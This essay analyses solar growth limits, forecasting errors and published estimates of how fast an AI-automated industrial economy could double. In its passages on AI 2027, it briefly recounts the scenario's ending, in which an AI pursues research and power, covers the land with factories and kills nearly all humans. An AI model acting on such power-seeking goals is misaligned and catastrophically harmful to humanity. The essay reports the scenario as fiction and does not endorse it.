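When F is tiny compared with L, the fleet's growth rate is almost exactly k. This rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling the fleet has filled. Annual additions peak at kL/4 at t₀, then fall.

Early data cannot reveal the ceiling. While the fleet is small, the formula reduces to

F(t) ≈ L e^(−kt₀) × e^(kt)

The data then determine k and the product L e^(−kt₀), but a higher ceiling with a later midpoint gives the same product. Suppose a fleet starts at 100 GW, close to the world total in 2012, with k equal to 0.27, or 31 percent a year. Here is how it would grow with two very different ceilings:

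| Years | Ceiling of 10 TW | Ceiling of 100 TW |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 GW | 100 GW |
| 5 | 375 GW | 385 GW |
| 10 | 1,307 GW | 1,468 GW |
| 15 | 3,670 GW | 5,433 GW |
| 20 | 6,910 GW | 18,142 GW |

After five years the two curves differ by less than 3 percent, although one has a ceiling ten times as high as the other's. After ten years they differ by 12 percent, which is still less than the difference between published counts of additions in 2025.

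The recent slowdown is a poor guide to the ceiling. On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls in a straight line as the fleet grows and reaches zero at the ceiling, so the ceiling can be calculated from two years of growth. Applied to the IEA PVPS fleet, with a 15 percent fall in additions for 2026, this method gives a different answer every year. The growth rate rose between 2022 and 2023, so those years imply no ceiling. The years 2023 and 2024 imply a ceiling of 8.8 TW, 2024 and 2025 imply 7.0 TW, and 2025 and 2026 imply 4.6 TW. Even after lowering its forecast, SolarPower Europe expects a fleet of 6.6 TW in 2030, which is above the last of these ceilings. The estimates mostly reflect one-off events, such as the Chinese booms of 2023 and 2025.

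A national market can also appear to reach a ceiling and later grow far beyond it. Spanish installations almost stopped after the boom of 2008, so a curve fitted in 2010 would have levelled off at about 3.5 GW of installed capacity. Spain had 59 GW at the end of 2025. The subsidy budget limited installations in 2009, but that limit stopped mattering when panels became cheap.

### Evidence from other energy technologies

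In *No quick switch to low-carbon energy* (2009), Shell researchers Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh proposed that a new energy source first grows about tenfold per decade, or 26 percent a year, until it supplies around 1 percent of world energy. Its growth then becomes roughly linear, adding a similar amount each year, until it settles at its share of the market.

Part of their explanation is that power plants and other energy equipment last 25 to 50 years, so only 2 to 4 percent needs replacing each year. A new source that grows faster than replacement and growth in total demand allow has to displace equipment that still works. Factories that expanded to supply a temporary boom would also lose their market when it ended.

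Solar fits the first part of this pattern well but the second part less well. It passed 1 percent of world energy in about 2019 if we count the fuel that a conventional power plant would have burned to produce the same electricity, or in about 2024 if we count only the electricity itself. Annual additions have risen sixfold since 2019, whereas linear growth would have kept them roughly constant. But they went from 602 GW in 2024 to 698 GW in 2025 and probably back to about 593 GW in 2026, which is consistent with linear growth and some noise. The linear phase may have started later, and at a higher share of world energy, than Kramer and Haigh expected.

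The argument about replacement also assumes that total energy demand grows slowly. If energy use were doubling every year, the need to displace existing equipment would limit solar much less, because new equipment could meet the added demand.

*National growth dynamics of wind and solar power compared to the growth required for global climate targets* (Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2021) fitted S-curves to each country's wind and solar output and selected the countries where growth had stopped accelerating. It measured the fastest growth on each curve as a share of the country's total electricity supply, so that large and small countries could be compared fairly. For solar, the typical maximum was 0.6 percent of supply a year, and the middle half of countries fell between 0.4 and 0.9 percent. Countries that started later had not reached higher maximums, even though they could buy cheaper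 and better panels.

This seriously challenged fast climate scenarios. In half of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C, world solar growth peaked at more than 1.4 percent of electricity supply a year. Yet world solar output grew by about 670 TWh in 2025, or roughly 2.2 percent of electricity demand, which is more than three times the typical national maximum. Many of the countries where solar growth seemed to have peaked, such as Spain, were between two booms. Measuring growth against total supply was still useful, because it identifies the difficulty that grids now face.

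### Forecasts that were too low

The history of solar forecasting is a reason to distrust any claim that growth has ended. In its 2009 *World Energy Outlook*, the IEA expected the world to have 244 GW of solar in 2030, but installed capacity passed that level in 2016. For years afterwards, the agency's main scenarios showed annual additions staying roughly flat, and each new edition started from a higher level than the last.

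Cost forecasts had the same problem. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6 percent a year, and none exceeded 6 percent. Costs actually fell about 15 percent a year. They argue that models should extrapolate from each technology's record, so they expect rapid solar growth to continue until solar supplies much of the world's energy.

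Nijsse, Mercure and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *The momentum of the solar energy transition*. In their model, which simulates how investors choose between power sources as costs change, solar comes to dominate world electricity by mid-century even without new climate policy. They also named obstacles that could prevent this, including unstable grids and a lack of finance in poorer countries. Grid instability has become a main constraint sooner than most forecasters expected.

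The IEA's latest forecast resembles its old ones, with annual additions recovering slowly from 547 GW in 2026 to 632 GW in 2030, about the same as in 2025. The forecast totals 3.6 TW for 2026 to 2031, an average of 600 GW a year (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). If it proved correct, installed capacity would grow by about 12 percent in 2030.

A flat forecast is better justified now than it was in 2009. Solar then supplied a negligible share of electricity, and its main obstacle was its cost, which was falling quickly. The main obstacle today is the low value of midday power, which falls further as more panels are installed. BloombergNEF attributes the slowdown to saturation in major markets. It notes that most analysts had underestimated solar for nearly two decades, but that in 2026 forecasts proved too high.

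The fall in 2026 is probably partly temporary, because China rushed to complete projects in 2025 that would otherwise have come later. But a return to additions growing by 30 percent a year looks unlikely while electricity demand grows by only a few percent. If China stays at 243 GW a year and additions in the rest of the world keep growing by 15 percent a year, the rate BloombergNEF expects for 2026, world additions would reach about 790 GW in 2030. That is a fifth above BloombergNEF's forecast, but it would mean growth of less than 4 percent a year since 2025. A much faster recovery would require batteries and new electricity demand to grow quickly enough to raise the value of midday power again.

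## 2020 to 2026: the case that an automated economy could double every year

Solar growth has slowed in a world where electricity use grows by only a few percent a year. The case for yearly doubling is about a different kind of economy, in which robots and factories can make more robots and factories without human labour, and demand for energy grows along with supply. Its proponents call the resulting acceleration in physical growth an industrial explosion.

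### Early versions of the argument

In 2020 the researcher Carl Shulman estimated that covering the Earth, including the oceans, with solar panels as efficient as the best laboratory cells would supply about a thousand times as much energy as people use. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so an economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach the limit of solar power on Earth in about a decade.

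Shulman did not think cheap panels alone would cause this. At a learning rate of 20 percent, producing five thousand times as much solar energy would make panels about 15 times cheaper, which is far too little to raise demand by the same factor. Energy was also a minor part of a panel's cost, and most of the rest was labour and equipment. Advanced robots could supply the labour, and Shulman thought a robotic economy might then expand its energy output a hundredfold, possibly very fast. In interviews from 2023 onwards he applied similar reasoning to industry as a whole.

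*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) gave the economic theory. For most of the last 10,000 years, more output supported more people, who had more ideas and produced more output, so growth accelerated. This feedback weakened when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer. AI could restore it, because an economy could again turn extra output into extra workers. Davidson called growth "explosive" if world output rose by more than 30 percent a year, a threshold close to solar's long-run average growth rate.

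### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known version of the claim, is a story that describes month by month how AI might develop if companies automated their own research. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. The story has two endings, and in the darker one the United States and China race to build superintelligence and have it by the end of 2027.

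In 2028 both countries set up special economic zones, where an AI plans production and the government waives most regulation. The AI directs human workers through their phones and augmented-reality glasses until there are enough robots. Most of the new factories make equipment for more factories. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. Fully self-sufficient zones would have a doubling time of "about a year", and trade with the rest of the economy shortens it. By early 2030 the zones have spread over much of the ocean. The AI spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills nearly all humans.

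One of the two main reasons Kokotajlo and colleagues give for expecting such speed is the Second World War, when the United States and other countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks. In the scenario, superintelligent managers carry out a similar conversion about five times as fast. American factories make about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of them might yield 100,000 robots a month. In the scenario's other ending, production reaches a million robots a month by the middle of 2028, within a few months of the first conversions.

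The other reason is that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. *AI 2027* supports this with a rough calculation. The Empire State Building weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. Tesla's Shanghai factory has 4.5 million square feet, so at the same weight per square foot it would weigh about 590,000 tons. The factory makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. On these figures, it produces its own weight in under five months.

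This is weak evidence about a whole economy. A car plant receives steel, glass, chips and many finished parts from other companies. To reproduce itself without outside help, an economy would also have to reproduce the mines, steel mills, chip factories and power stations behind the plant, and some of these produce much less per ton of equipment. Kokotajlo and colleagues also point to plants and insects that double in weeks and bacteria that double in hours. Those examples show that fast replication is physically possible, but they provide little evidence about machines that anyone knows how to build.

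*AI 2027* says little about energy. It mentions "solar panels, etc." and possibly fusion, but not how much power the robots and factories would use or how fast panel production would have to grow. In its scenario, the robot economy buys energy and raw materials from the human economy until the two are about the same size. This makes the first few doublings much easier, just as foreign machines and silicon helped Chinese solar manufacturers double their output yearly in the 2000s. Once the robot economy is as large as the human one, it has to double its own energy supply.

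### Two estimates from Forethought

A month after *AI 2027*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar published *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They tried to estimate the initial doubling time with current technology, assuming that AI was cheap and abundant and could control robots as well as people control their bodies. For comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, or about 12 percent growth a year.

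The preferred estimate compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022 American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all of that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years (5.4/2.6 = 2.1). This overstates the doubling time, because new factories could start producing before the two years were up. With continuous reinvestment, the stock grows at 2.6/5.4 = 0.48 per year and doubles in ln 2/0.48 = 1.4 years, ignoring wear.

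Davidson and Hadshar then adjust for what the calculation leaves out. Robots would have to replace human labour, which is roughly half the cost of making capital goods, but Davidson and Hadshar expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh this. Large factories often take more than a year to build, though ambitious companies have built some in less. Superhuman management might multiply productivity by two to four. They conclude that the doubling time would be about a year or less.

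The estimate counts only manufacturers' own capital. Factories also need electricity, ore and transport, which take a lot of equipment to supply. Power stations are especially expensive relative to their revenue, so including them would lengthen the doubling time.

The other estimate is based on how long a robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock could work three times as many hours, and if it were also twice as productive per hour, it would earn $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

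Davidson and Hadshar think this is too optimistic, mainly because today's robot prices include only a small yearly charge for the factory. If a company normally spreads the cost of a factory over ten years but needs a second factory within one, the charge is ten times as high. Building factories in weeks instead of a year or two would also be very expensive. These problems largely disappear at a doubling time of two years, so Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of one to two years. They then lower the estimate to about a year or less because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

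They rightly give this method less weight, because robots would earn human wages only while labour was scarce. After several doublings there would be far more robots, and each would earn much less. The five-month figure shows how strong the incentive to build the first robots would be, but it does not measure how quickly an economy could reproduce its machines.

Forethought also expects growth to speed up. If robots become twice as easy to make, their number can grow twice as fast. Evidence from other industries suggests that making them twice as easy to make might take one to five doublings of cumulative production. Solar modules are in the middle of that range, since their cost halves after 3.1 doublings at a learning rate of 20 percent. Suppose the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and so on. All further doublings would then take 3 + 1.5 + 0.75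 + … years, which never exceeds six. Physical limits would end this acceleration much earlier. Davidson and Hadshar suggest a fastest doubling time of days or weeks, based on how quickly fruit flies and rats multiply.

### Binder's input-output calculation

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) dealt with the main gap in these estimates by including the whole supply chain. The first part of the series covers how fast an automated economy could grow using today's production methods.

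The calculation starts from American government tables that divide the economy into 398 sectors. For each sector they show how much steel, electricity, machinery and everything else it uses up to make a dollar of output. Binder adds how much equipment and how many buildings each sector needs, and how fast they wear out. If nobody consumes or exports anything, then

x = Ax + Dx + K(dx/dt)

Here x lists the output of every sector. Ax is the part used up as materials, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and K(dx/dt) is the new capital needed to expand. If every sector grows at the same rate g, then dx/dt = gx, and

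x − Ax − Dx = gKx

The left side is the output that remains after replacing used materials and worn-out capital, and the right side is the new capital needed to grow at rate g. Only one mix of sectors solves this equation with positive output in every sector. The g for that mix is the maximum growth rate, which is how fast the economy can expand if all output is reinvested in making more capital.

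Suppose an economy makes only machines, and that making a dollar's worth of them each year uses up 50 cents' worth as parts, wears out 8 cents' worth and requires 70 cents' worth to be in place. That leaves 42 cents for expansion, so the economy can grow at 0.42/0.70 = 0.60 per year and double in just under 14 months.

With free labour, Binder's figure for the real American tables is almost the same, at 0.61 per year. The table shows how the rate falls with each added cost. All rates are continuous, so 0.69 per year means doubling once a year.

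| Costs included (each row adds to the one above) | Factories run as now | Factories run around the clock | Doubling time, around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials and capital only (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
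| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Running around the clock here still leaves time for maintenance and cooling. If every plant ran all 168 hours of the week, the maximum growth rate, counting all costs except consumption, would be 0.95 per year, or a doubling time of nine months.

Robots and computing make little difference to the growth rate because they are cheap compared with the labour they replace. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body does about $260,000 of work a year, and that a $425,000 share of a data centre can run the AI for about 130 workers. If both costs were ten times higher, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, and the doubling time would rise to a year and a half.

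Delays matter more. A simple model, similar to one in Part 3 of the series, shows why. Suppose capital could grow at a rate a without delays, but new capital takes τ years to start working. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ)

With a = 0.79, a delay of six months lowers growth to 0.59, and a delay of two years lowers it to 0.37. Delays reduce growth less in Binder's full model, because only buildings have long delays. Materials also arrive gradually during construction, so a factory that takes six months to build ties up the average dollar for only three months. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years, and polysilicon plants took up to three years in the 2000s.

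The result does not depend much on using American data. In coarser tables for 18 rich countries, the rate with free labour ranges from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54. This range leaves out Britain and Ireland, which Binder excludes because of problems with their data. The tables do not cover China, which makes most of the world's solar panels.

However, no existing economy has the right mix of sectors. Construction would have to rise from 5 to 20 percent of output, and machinery from 1 to 17 percent. Binder estimates in Part 2 that the change would take several years, and growth would be slower until then.

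### How much of its output would the economy reinvest?

The final row of the table brings the doubling time to about two years, which Binder describes as the result of moderate saving. The calculation uses a standard economic model of how people divide output between consumption now and investment for later. If r is the maximum growth rate, people choose

g = (r − ρ)/η

where ρ measures how much they prefer the present to the future and η how strongly they prefer a steady level of consumption. Values of 0.1 and 1.5 reproduce Binder's results to within rounding.

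"Moderate" saving in this case is very high. An economy that could grow at 0.59 per year but grows at 0.32 is reinvesting about 54 percent of its net output. The world has typically invested about 25 percent of its output, and that includes replacing worn-out equipment. If the automated economy reinvested only 25 percent, it would grow at about 0.15 per year and double in a little under five years.

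Binder replies that people and countries that invest more will soon outgrow those that invest less. If two equal countries can both grow at 0.8 per year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will be twice the size of the second after two years. This is a good reason to expect high investment during a military or commercial race, but a weaker one if the leading countries agree to limit it.

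A continuous growth rate of 0.32 equals 38 percent a year. So with Binder's central assumptions about saving, the whole automated economy would grow about as fast as solar did in its better periods. That forecast is much closer to the solar record than yearly doubling is.

### The cost of a solar-powered economy

Energy supply has a large effect on Binder's results. Oil cannot support much growth with current production methods, because doubling the world's capital stock would take an estimated 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and only about 1,500 billion can still be recovered. Coal is plentiful, but burning it on this scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

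Binder therefore calculated how fast the economy could grow if one technology supplied all its electricity and electricity replaced most direct use of fossil fuels. The calculation includes the cost of robots and computing, and assumes that factories run around the clock and that there are no delays or consumption.

| Source of electricity | Growth rate, 2023 technology | Growth rate, projected 2030 technology |
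|---|---|---|
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The comparable rate is 0.79 with today's fossil fuel supply and 0.45 with solar and batteries at projected 2030 costs, so the doubling time rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years. This is mainly because solar panels and batteries require a lot of capital before they deliver any energy, whereas gas plants are cheap to build and their operators buy fuel as they need it. Binder has acknowledged that four hours of storage would not be enough for a reliable supply from solar alone, so the true cost could be higher.

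This is hard to reconcile with the headline results. The row for more expensive mining and energy shows growth falling only from 0.79 to 0.70, and Binder says it covers the switch to a renewable grid. The separate calculation for solar with batteries gives a much larger reduction. If delays then slow a solar-powered economy in the same proportion as in the main table, it would grow at about 0.38 and double every 1.8 years, even with everything reinvested. A mixture of solar, wind and nuclear power would probably allow faster growth, but Part 1 gives yearly doubling only if energy is cheaper than it would be from the most obvious solar-based supply.

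### Faster growth with existing methods

Part 3 of Binder's series argues that Part 1 was too conservative, because companies would change their methods once labour was nearly free. It estimates that the maximum growth rate without any new inventions is 1 to 2 per year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

The most reliable gain is from removing what exists only for human workers, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. This raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88, after accounting for delays and the cost of robots. Binder also expects AI to bring average factories closer to the best ones, build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and use more robot labour in place of specialised machines. Cheaper equipment makes sense in a fast-growing economy because a machine that lasts 30 years does most of its work when the economy is enormously larger. All of these changes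 together raise the rate to about 1.3.

The remaining gain comes from old production methods. Binder found that, with free labour, American industry could have reproduced its capital more than twice as fast in 1947 as it could today. Companies have spent decades replacing workers with machines, which saves wages but requires more capital. If robot workers were cheap, a steel mill with fifty of them and simple equipment could be a better investment than a modern mill with five. Letting the model choose methods from several decades, together with most of the other changes, raises the rate to between 1.7 and 1.8.

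If people saved as in Part 1, a maximum growth rate of 1 to 2 per year would mean doubling roughly every 7 to 14 months. Part 3 therefore supports yearly doubling better than Part 1 does, but it is more speculative. Nobody has built a modern economy from 1940s methods and short-lived machines, and Binder did not recalculate the effect of depleting resources. Older plants also often used more energy for the same output, which would be a serious disadvantage if energy were the slowest thing to expand.

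### Yearly doubling as a slowdown

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which had published *AI 2027*, released a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. It recommends a plan rather than forecasting events. In it, the United States and China agree to monitor each other's data centres and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that matches the most capable humans and use it to work on making later systems safe.

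Even under this restraint, yearly growth reaches double and even triple digits, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the scenario. The two governments confine AI-driven growth to monitored economic zones, partly because small differences in growth rates would quickly upset the balance of power. If American output grew by 150 percent a year and Chinese output by 100 percent, America would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. The two governments eventually cap growth at one doubling a year.

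According to a footnote in the scenario, quoted by a reader, world output grows by roughly "200x orders of magnitude" in the 2030s. This is clearly a slip for 200 times, since the average person's wealth also rises about 200-fold in the same footnote. A factor of 200 is 7.6 doublings, so over ten years output doubles every 1.3 years on average, or grows by 70 percent a year. Doubling every year for ten years would give a factor of 1,024. The lower total makes sense if growth starts slowly, since three years at 16 percent followed by seven years of doubling would multiply output by almost exactly 200.

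The average rate is equivalent to a continuous rate of 0.53, well above the 0.32 that Binder gets with moderate saving and today's methods. Output could grow that fast if the zones reinvested nearly everything, or if production methods improved about as much as Part 3 suggests. Yearly doubling is therefore not a cautious lower estimate, even though it comes from a slowdown scenario. That scenario slows AI research and robot production but still assumes that AI can automate nearly all work by the mid-2030s.

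### Why most economists expect much less

Economists forecast annual growth less than a tenth as fast as a yearly doubling. Goldman Sachs economists expect AI to add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek expect 2.8 (both listed in Cunningham, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, 2025). Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* treats GDP 32 percent higher by 2030 as an extreme case, while an economy that doubled every year would grow that much in under five months.

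People who work on AI disagree among themselves too. According to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, while Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, advised people to expect economic doublings in the 2030s. A speaker in *AI in 2040*, a podcast from the research institute Epoch AI, joked that economists would think a forecast of 10 percent growth by 2035 was insanely high and AI researchers would think it was insanely low.

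Binder argues that to forecast slow growth is to forecast that AI will not automate the whole economy. This explains much of the gap. In a survey reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 47 percent chance to a "moderate" path for 2030, in which robots can move around homes and do basic tasks. Such robots could not run a steel industry, so modest growth is a reasonable forecast for that path.

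Automation alone does not explain how an economy could double every year. RAND modelled an economy from 2025 to 2045 in which AI agents could replace workers and copy themselves. On average, it grew only 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one in which AI assisted workers without replacing them. With that increase, an economy that would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year would take about 12 years to double.

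Much of the remaining disagreement is about bottlenecks. If some essential goods or services stay scarce, making everything else cheaper adds less and less to total output. Binder's calculation avoids many of these bottlenecks because it includes only what is needed to make more capital. Hospitals, schools and restaurants could hold back GDP without slowing the production of steel, robots and solar panels. So the industrial core might double every year while measured GDP grew more slowly, and the industrial core matters more for energy supply.

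It is hard to tell which bottlenecks a growth model should include. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* warns that adding them until growth looks reasonable can amount to choosing the answer in advance. Its researchers now think explosive growth could occur in a wider range of scenarios than they once did. But their model implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, far more than anyone planned, so either investors are making a huge mistake or the model leaves out something important.

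### Chips and other narrow bottlenecks

Some readers of Binder's work objected that advanced chips might be the real limit on growth. The most advanced chip factories depend on lithography machines, which print the circuits and are too complicated to produce quickly. If every robot needs a chip and chip production cannot double in a year, robot production cannot double either, even if steel is cheap.

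Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital required, even on pessimistic assumptions. Data centres account for only 0.5 percent of output in the fastest-growing economy, and electronics for 6 percent. The economy could therefore afford to spend far more on chip factories and start them earlier, or use older chips that are easier to make. But Binder has not studied the question in detail, and accepts that a bottleneck within one sector might go unnoticed in a model with such broad sectors.

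Solar gives some support to both sides. A shortage of one material, polysilicon, held back the whole industry in the 2000s, but Chinese producers later nearly doubled their polysilicon capacity two years in a row. A narrow bottleneck seems more likely to delay a doubling by a year or two than to stop growth for good, unless several appear at once.

### Can robots really run factories?

All these estimates assume that robots can do almost any physical job. Defenders of *AI 2040* argue that robots will reach this point soon after AI learns to do AI research, because the same systems could solve the remaining problems in robotics. One critic with experience of industrial sites answered that people in research labs underestimate practical work. Folding sheet metal, for example, sounds basic but is extremely hard to automate. The critic thought self-building factories would take years to get running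 even in the most aggressive case, because of permits, raw materials and logistics.

Partial automation would support yearly doubling only for a while. Suppose robots did 90 percent of the work in every factory and people did the rest. The same workforce could then run about ten times as many factories, which allows a little over three doublings. At 99 percent, it could run about a hundred times as many, which allows between six and seven. Sustained yearly doubling requires nearly complete automation, or enough people moving into the remaining jobs to prevent a labor shortage for several years.

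Forethought expects an intermediate stage that would not need robots. AI could direct human workers, make average firms as well run as the best, and move office workers into physical jobs. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. That would be a one-time gain, so it could not keep the economy doubling.

### Who would want it?

A maximum growth rate is the rate an economy could reach if it reinvested everything. One sceptical reader asked who would buy all the output, since production today depends on someone at the end of the chain wanting the product. On this view, as long as people control the economy, it can grow only as fast as their demand does.

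Others replied that an automated economy could grow for reasons largely unrelated to consumer demand. Rival countries might build factories to make weapons, and an arms race has no obvious end point. Governments or wealthy owners might pursue vast projects of their own. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, an AI decides to keep expanding the economy to gain more research and power, and human demand hardly matters.

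The sceptic seems right that these are rather specific scenarios and not a natural continuation of ordinary economic growth. Cheap goods would raise consumption greatly, but few people would choose to double their spending every year for a decade while also reinvesting most of their income. Sustained yearly doubling therefore requires someone with the power to keep reinvesting, a strong motive to do it, and no effective agreement to stop. In *AI 2040*, governments have such an agreement and use it to limit growth to one doubling a year.

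## How the energy used to make panels limits growth

The energy payback time of a solar installation is how long it must run to generate as much energy as was used to build it. This limits how fast solar power can grow using only the energy it produces, however cheap labour and materials become.

### The limit

Suppose a fleet delivers an average power P and has an energy payback time of T years. Adding one gigawatt of average output then takes T gigawatt-years of energy. A fleet that grows at a continuous rate r adds rP each year, so making the new panels takes r × P × T of energy a year. Dividing by the fleet's output, P, gives the share that goes into its own expansion:

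share = r × T

A fleet of panels that supplies the energy to make new panels cannot use more energy than it produces, so its continuous growth rate, r, cannot exceed 1/T, where T is the time a panel takes to generate the energy used to make it. Growth of 30 percent a year is a continuous rate of 0.26 per year, and doubling every year is 0.69.

| Energy payback time | Share of output used at 30% growth | Share used at yearly doubling | Fastest possible doubling |
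|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years | 13% | 35% | 4 months |
| 1 year | 26% | 69% | 8 months |
| 1.5 years | 39% | 104% | 12.5 months |

Yearly doubling is therefore impossible if the payback time is longer than 1.44 years (1/0.69). Even with a payback time of one year, only 31 percent of the fleet's output would be left for steel mills, robots, data centres and households.

The true share is higher, because factories use the energy before the panels produce any. If the average delay is τ years, the fleet grows by a factor of e^(rτ) in the meantime, and the share becomes r × T × e^(rτ). If the fleet doubles every year and the payback time is one year, a six-month delay raises the share from 69 to 98 percent. At 30 percent annual growth, the same delay raises it from 26 to 30 percent.

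The limit does not apply while other power plants can supply the rest of the energy needed to make panels. With a payback time of one year, doubling the solar capacity installed by the end of 2025 would take as much energy as that capacity can produce in a year, or about 11 percent of world electricity demand. The next doubling would take 22 percent of today's demand and the one after that 44 percent, so other plants could make up the shortfall for only a few doublings.

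### Payback times of current panels

*Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV systems* (Stucki, Götz and colleagues, 2024) estimates an energy payback time of 1.0 year for a European rooftop system with monocrystalline silicon panels, the dominant type. The estimate is 1.2 years for multicrystalline panels and 0.8 for thin-film cadmium telluride panels. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) also gives about one year, depending on location.

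The estimate of 1.0 year assumes a European roof with modest sunlight, where each kilowatt of panels generates 976 kilowatt-hours a year, a capacity factor of 11 percent. At the world average of 13 percent, the same system would recover the energy used to make it in about ten months.

Most of this energy goes into heat for the factories, materials such as glass and aluminium, transport, mounting structures and inverters. The production steps from raw silicon to finished module use roughly 270 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilowatt of panels, nearly half of it in polysilicon plants. The panels return this electricity in a little over three months, out of a total payback time of one year. The estimate combines the electricity use that Stucki and colleagues list for each step with the roughly 510 grams of silicon per square metre of panel implied by their figures for wafer thickness and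 sawing losses.

*Re-assessment of net energy production and greenhouse gas emissions avoidance* (Louwen, van Sark and colleagues, 2016) converted 40 studies published between 1976 and 2014 to the same assumptions about sunlight and performance. The energy payback time fell from about five years in 1992 to about one year. With each doubling of installed capacity, the energy needed to make a system fell by 12 to 13 percent and module prices fell by 20 percent.

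Newer data suggest further improvement, but the amount is uncertain. *Life Cycle Inventories of Photovoltaic Systems* (Götz, Deuber and colleagues, 2026) updated the standard figures for materials and energy with data on 83 factories. *Life Cycle Inventories and Analysis of PV Systems* (Stucki, 2026) used these data to calculate emissions of 19.7 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour for a European rooftop system, 45 percent less than the 35.8 grams in the previous update. Energy use probably fell by a smaller percentage. The factories supplied their data for French tenders that reward low emissions, so they may be cleaner than average, and the new calculation assumes a larger system with slightly higher output.

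Future gains from improving existing factories look modest. According to pv magazine, IRENA expects electricity use to fall between 2025 and 2030 by 6 percent for polysilicon, ingots and wafers, 25 percent for cells and 20 percent for modules. Weighted by each step's current use, total electricity use would fall by about a tenth.

### Electricity or primary energy?

Nearly all published payback times count primary energy, which includes the heat that power stations lose when they turn fuel into electricity. Louwen and colleagues assume that a power station delivers 0.311 units of electricity for each unit of primary energy, so each kilowatt-hour from a solar panel counts as saving 3.2 kilowatt-hours of fuel.

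If factories used only electricity, this would make no difference, because their energy use would increase by the same factor as the panel's output. But they also burn fuel directly, for example to melt glass. Let E be the electricity used to build a system, F the fuel burned directly and P the electricity that the system produces in a year. The payback time in primary energy is

(E/0.311 + F) / (P/0.311) = (E + 0.311F) / P

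This calculation counts a unit of fuel as less than a third of a unit of electricity, which is reasonable as long as the fuel could otherwise be burned in a power station. In an economy that runs entirely on solar power, electricity must replace the fuel, so the payback time is closer to (E + F)/P.

About 0.28 years of the one-year payback time in Europe comes from factory electricity. If the other 0.72 years came entirely from burning fuel, and electricity had to replace it unit for unit, that part would become 2.3 years (0.72/0.311) and the total 2.6 years. This is an upper limit, because producers already smelt aluminium with electricity, and electric furnaces and motors waste less energy than those that burn fuel. So the payback time for an all-solar economy is between 1 and 2.6 years on European roofs. Yearly doubling would be possible at the low end of this range but not at the high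 end.

The primary energy method also distorts comparisons between countries. A press release from the science news service idw gives payback times for similar Chinese-made panels of 0.44 years in India and 1.42 years in Canada. India is sunnier than Canada, but not three times as sunny, so much of the gap probably comes from the local grids. The method counts more energy as saved when a panel replaces power from an inefficient coal plant than when it replaces hydropower.

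### When solar began to yield net energy

For much of its history, the solar industry grew faster than 1/T and used more energy than its panels produced. In 2013, Michael Dale and Sally Benson of Stanford University compared the electricity from all installed panels with the energy used to make new ones, to estimate when this changed (Golden 2013, *Global solar photovoltaic industry is likely now a net energy producer*). Around 2008 the industry used 75 percent more energy than it produced. In 2012 it probably produced about as much as it used, and Dale and Benson expected its cumulative production to catch up with its cumulative use between 2015 and 2020.

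The formula fits their estimate for 2008. Total installed capacity grew by about 61 percent that year, a continuous rate of 0.48. If the industry used 1.75 times its output, the payback time was about 3.6 years (1.75/0.48). That falls between the averages that Louwen and colleagues cite from a review of studies from 2005 to 2013, which were 3.1 years for multicrystalline systems and 4.1 for monocrystalline ones.

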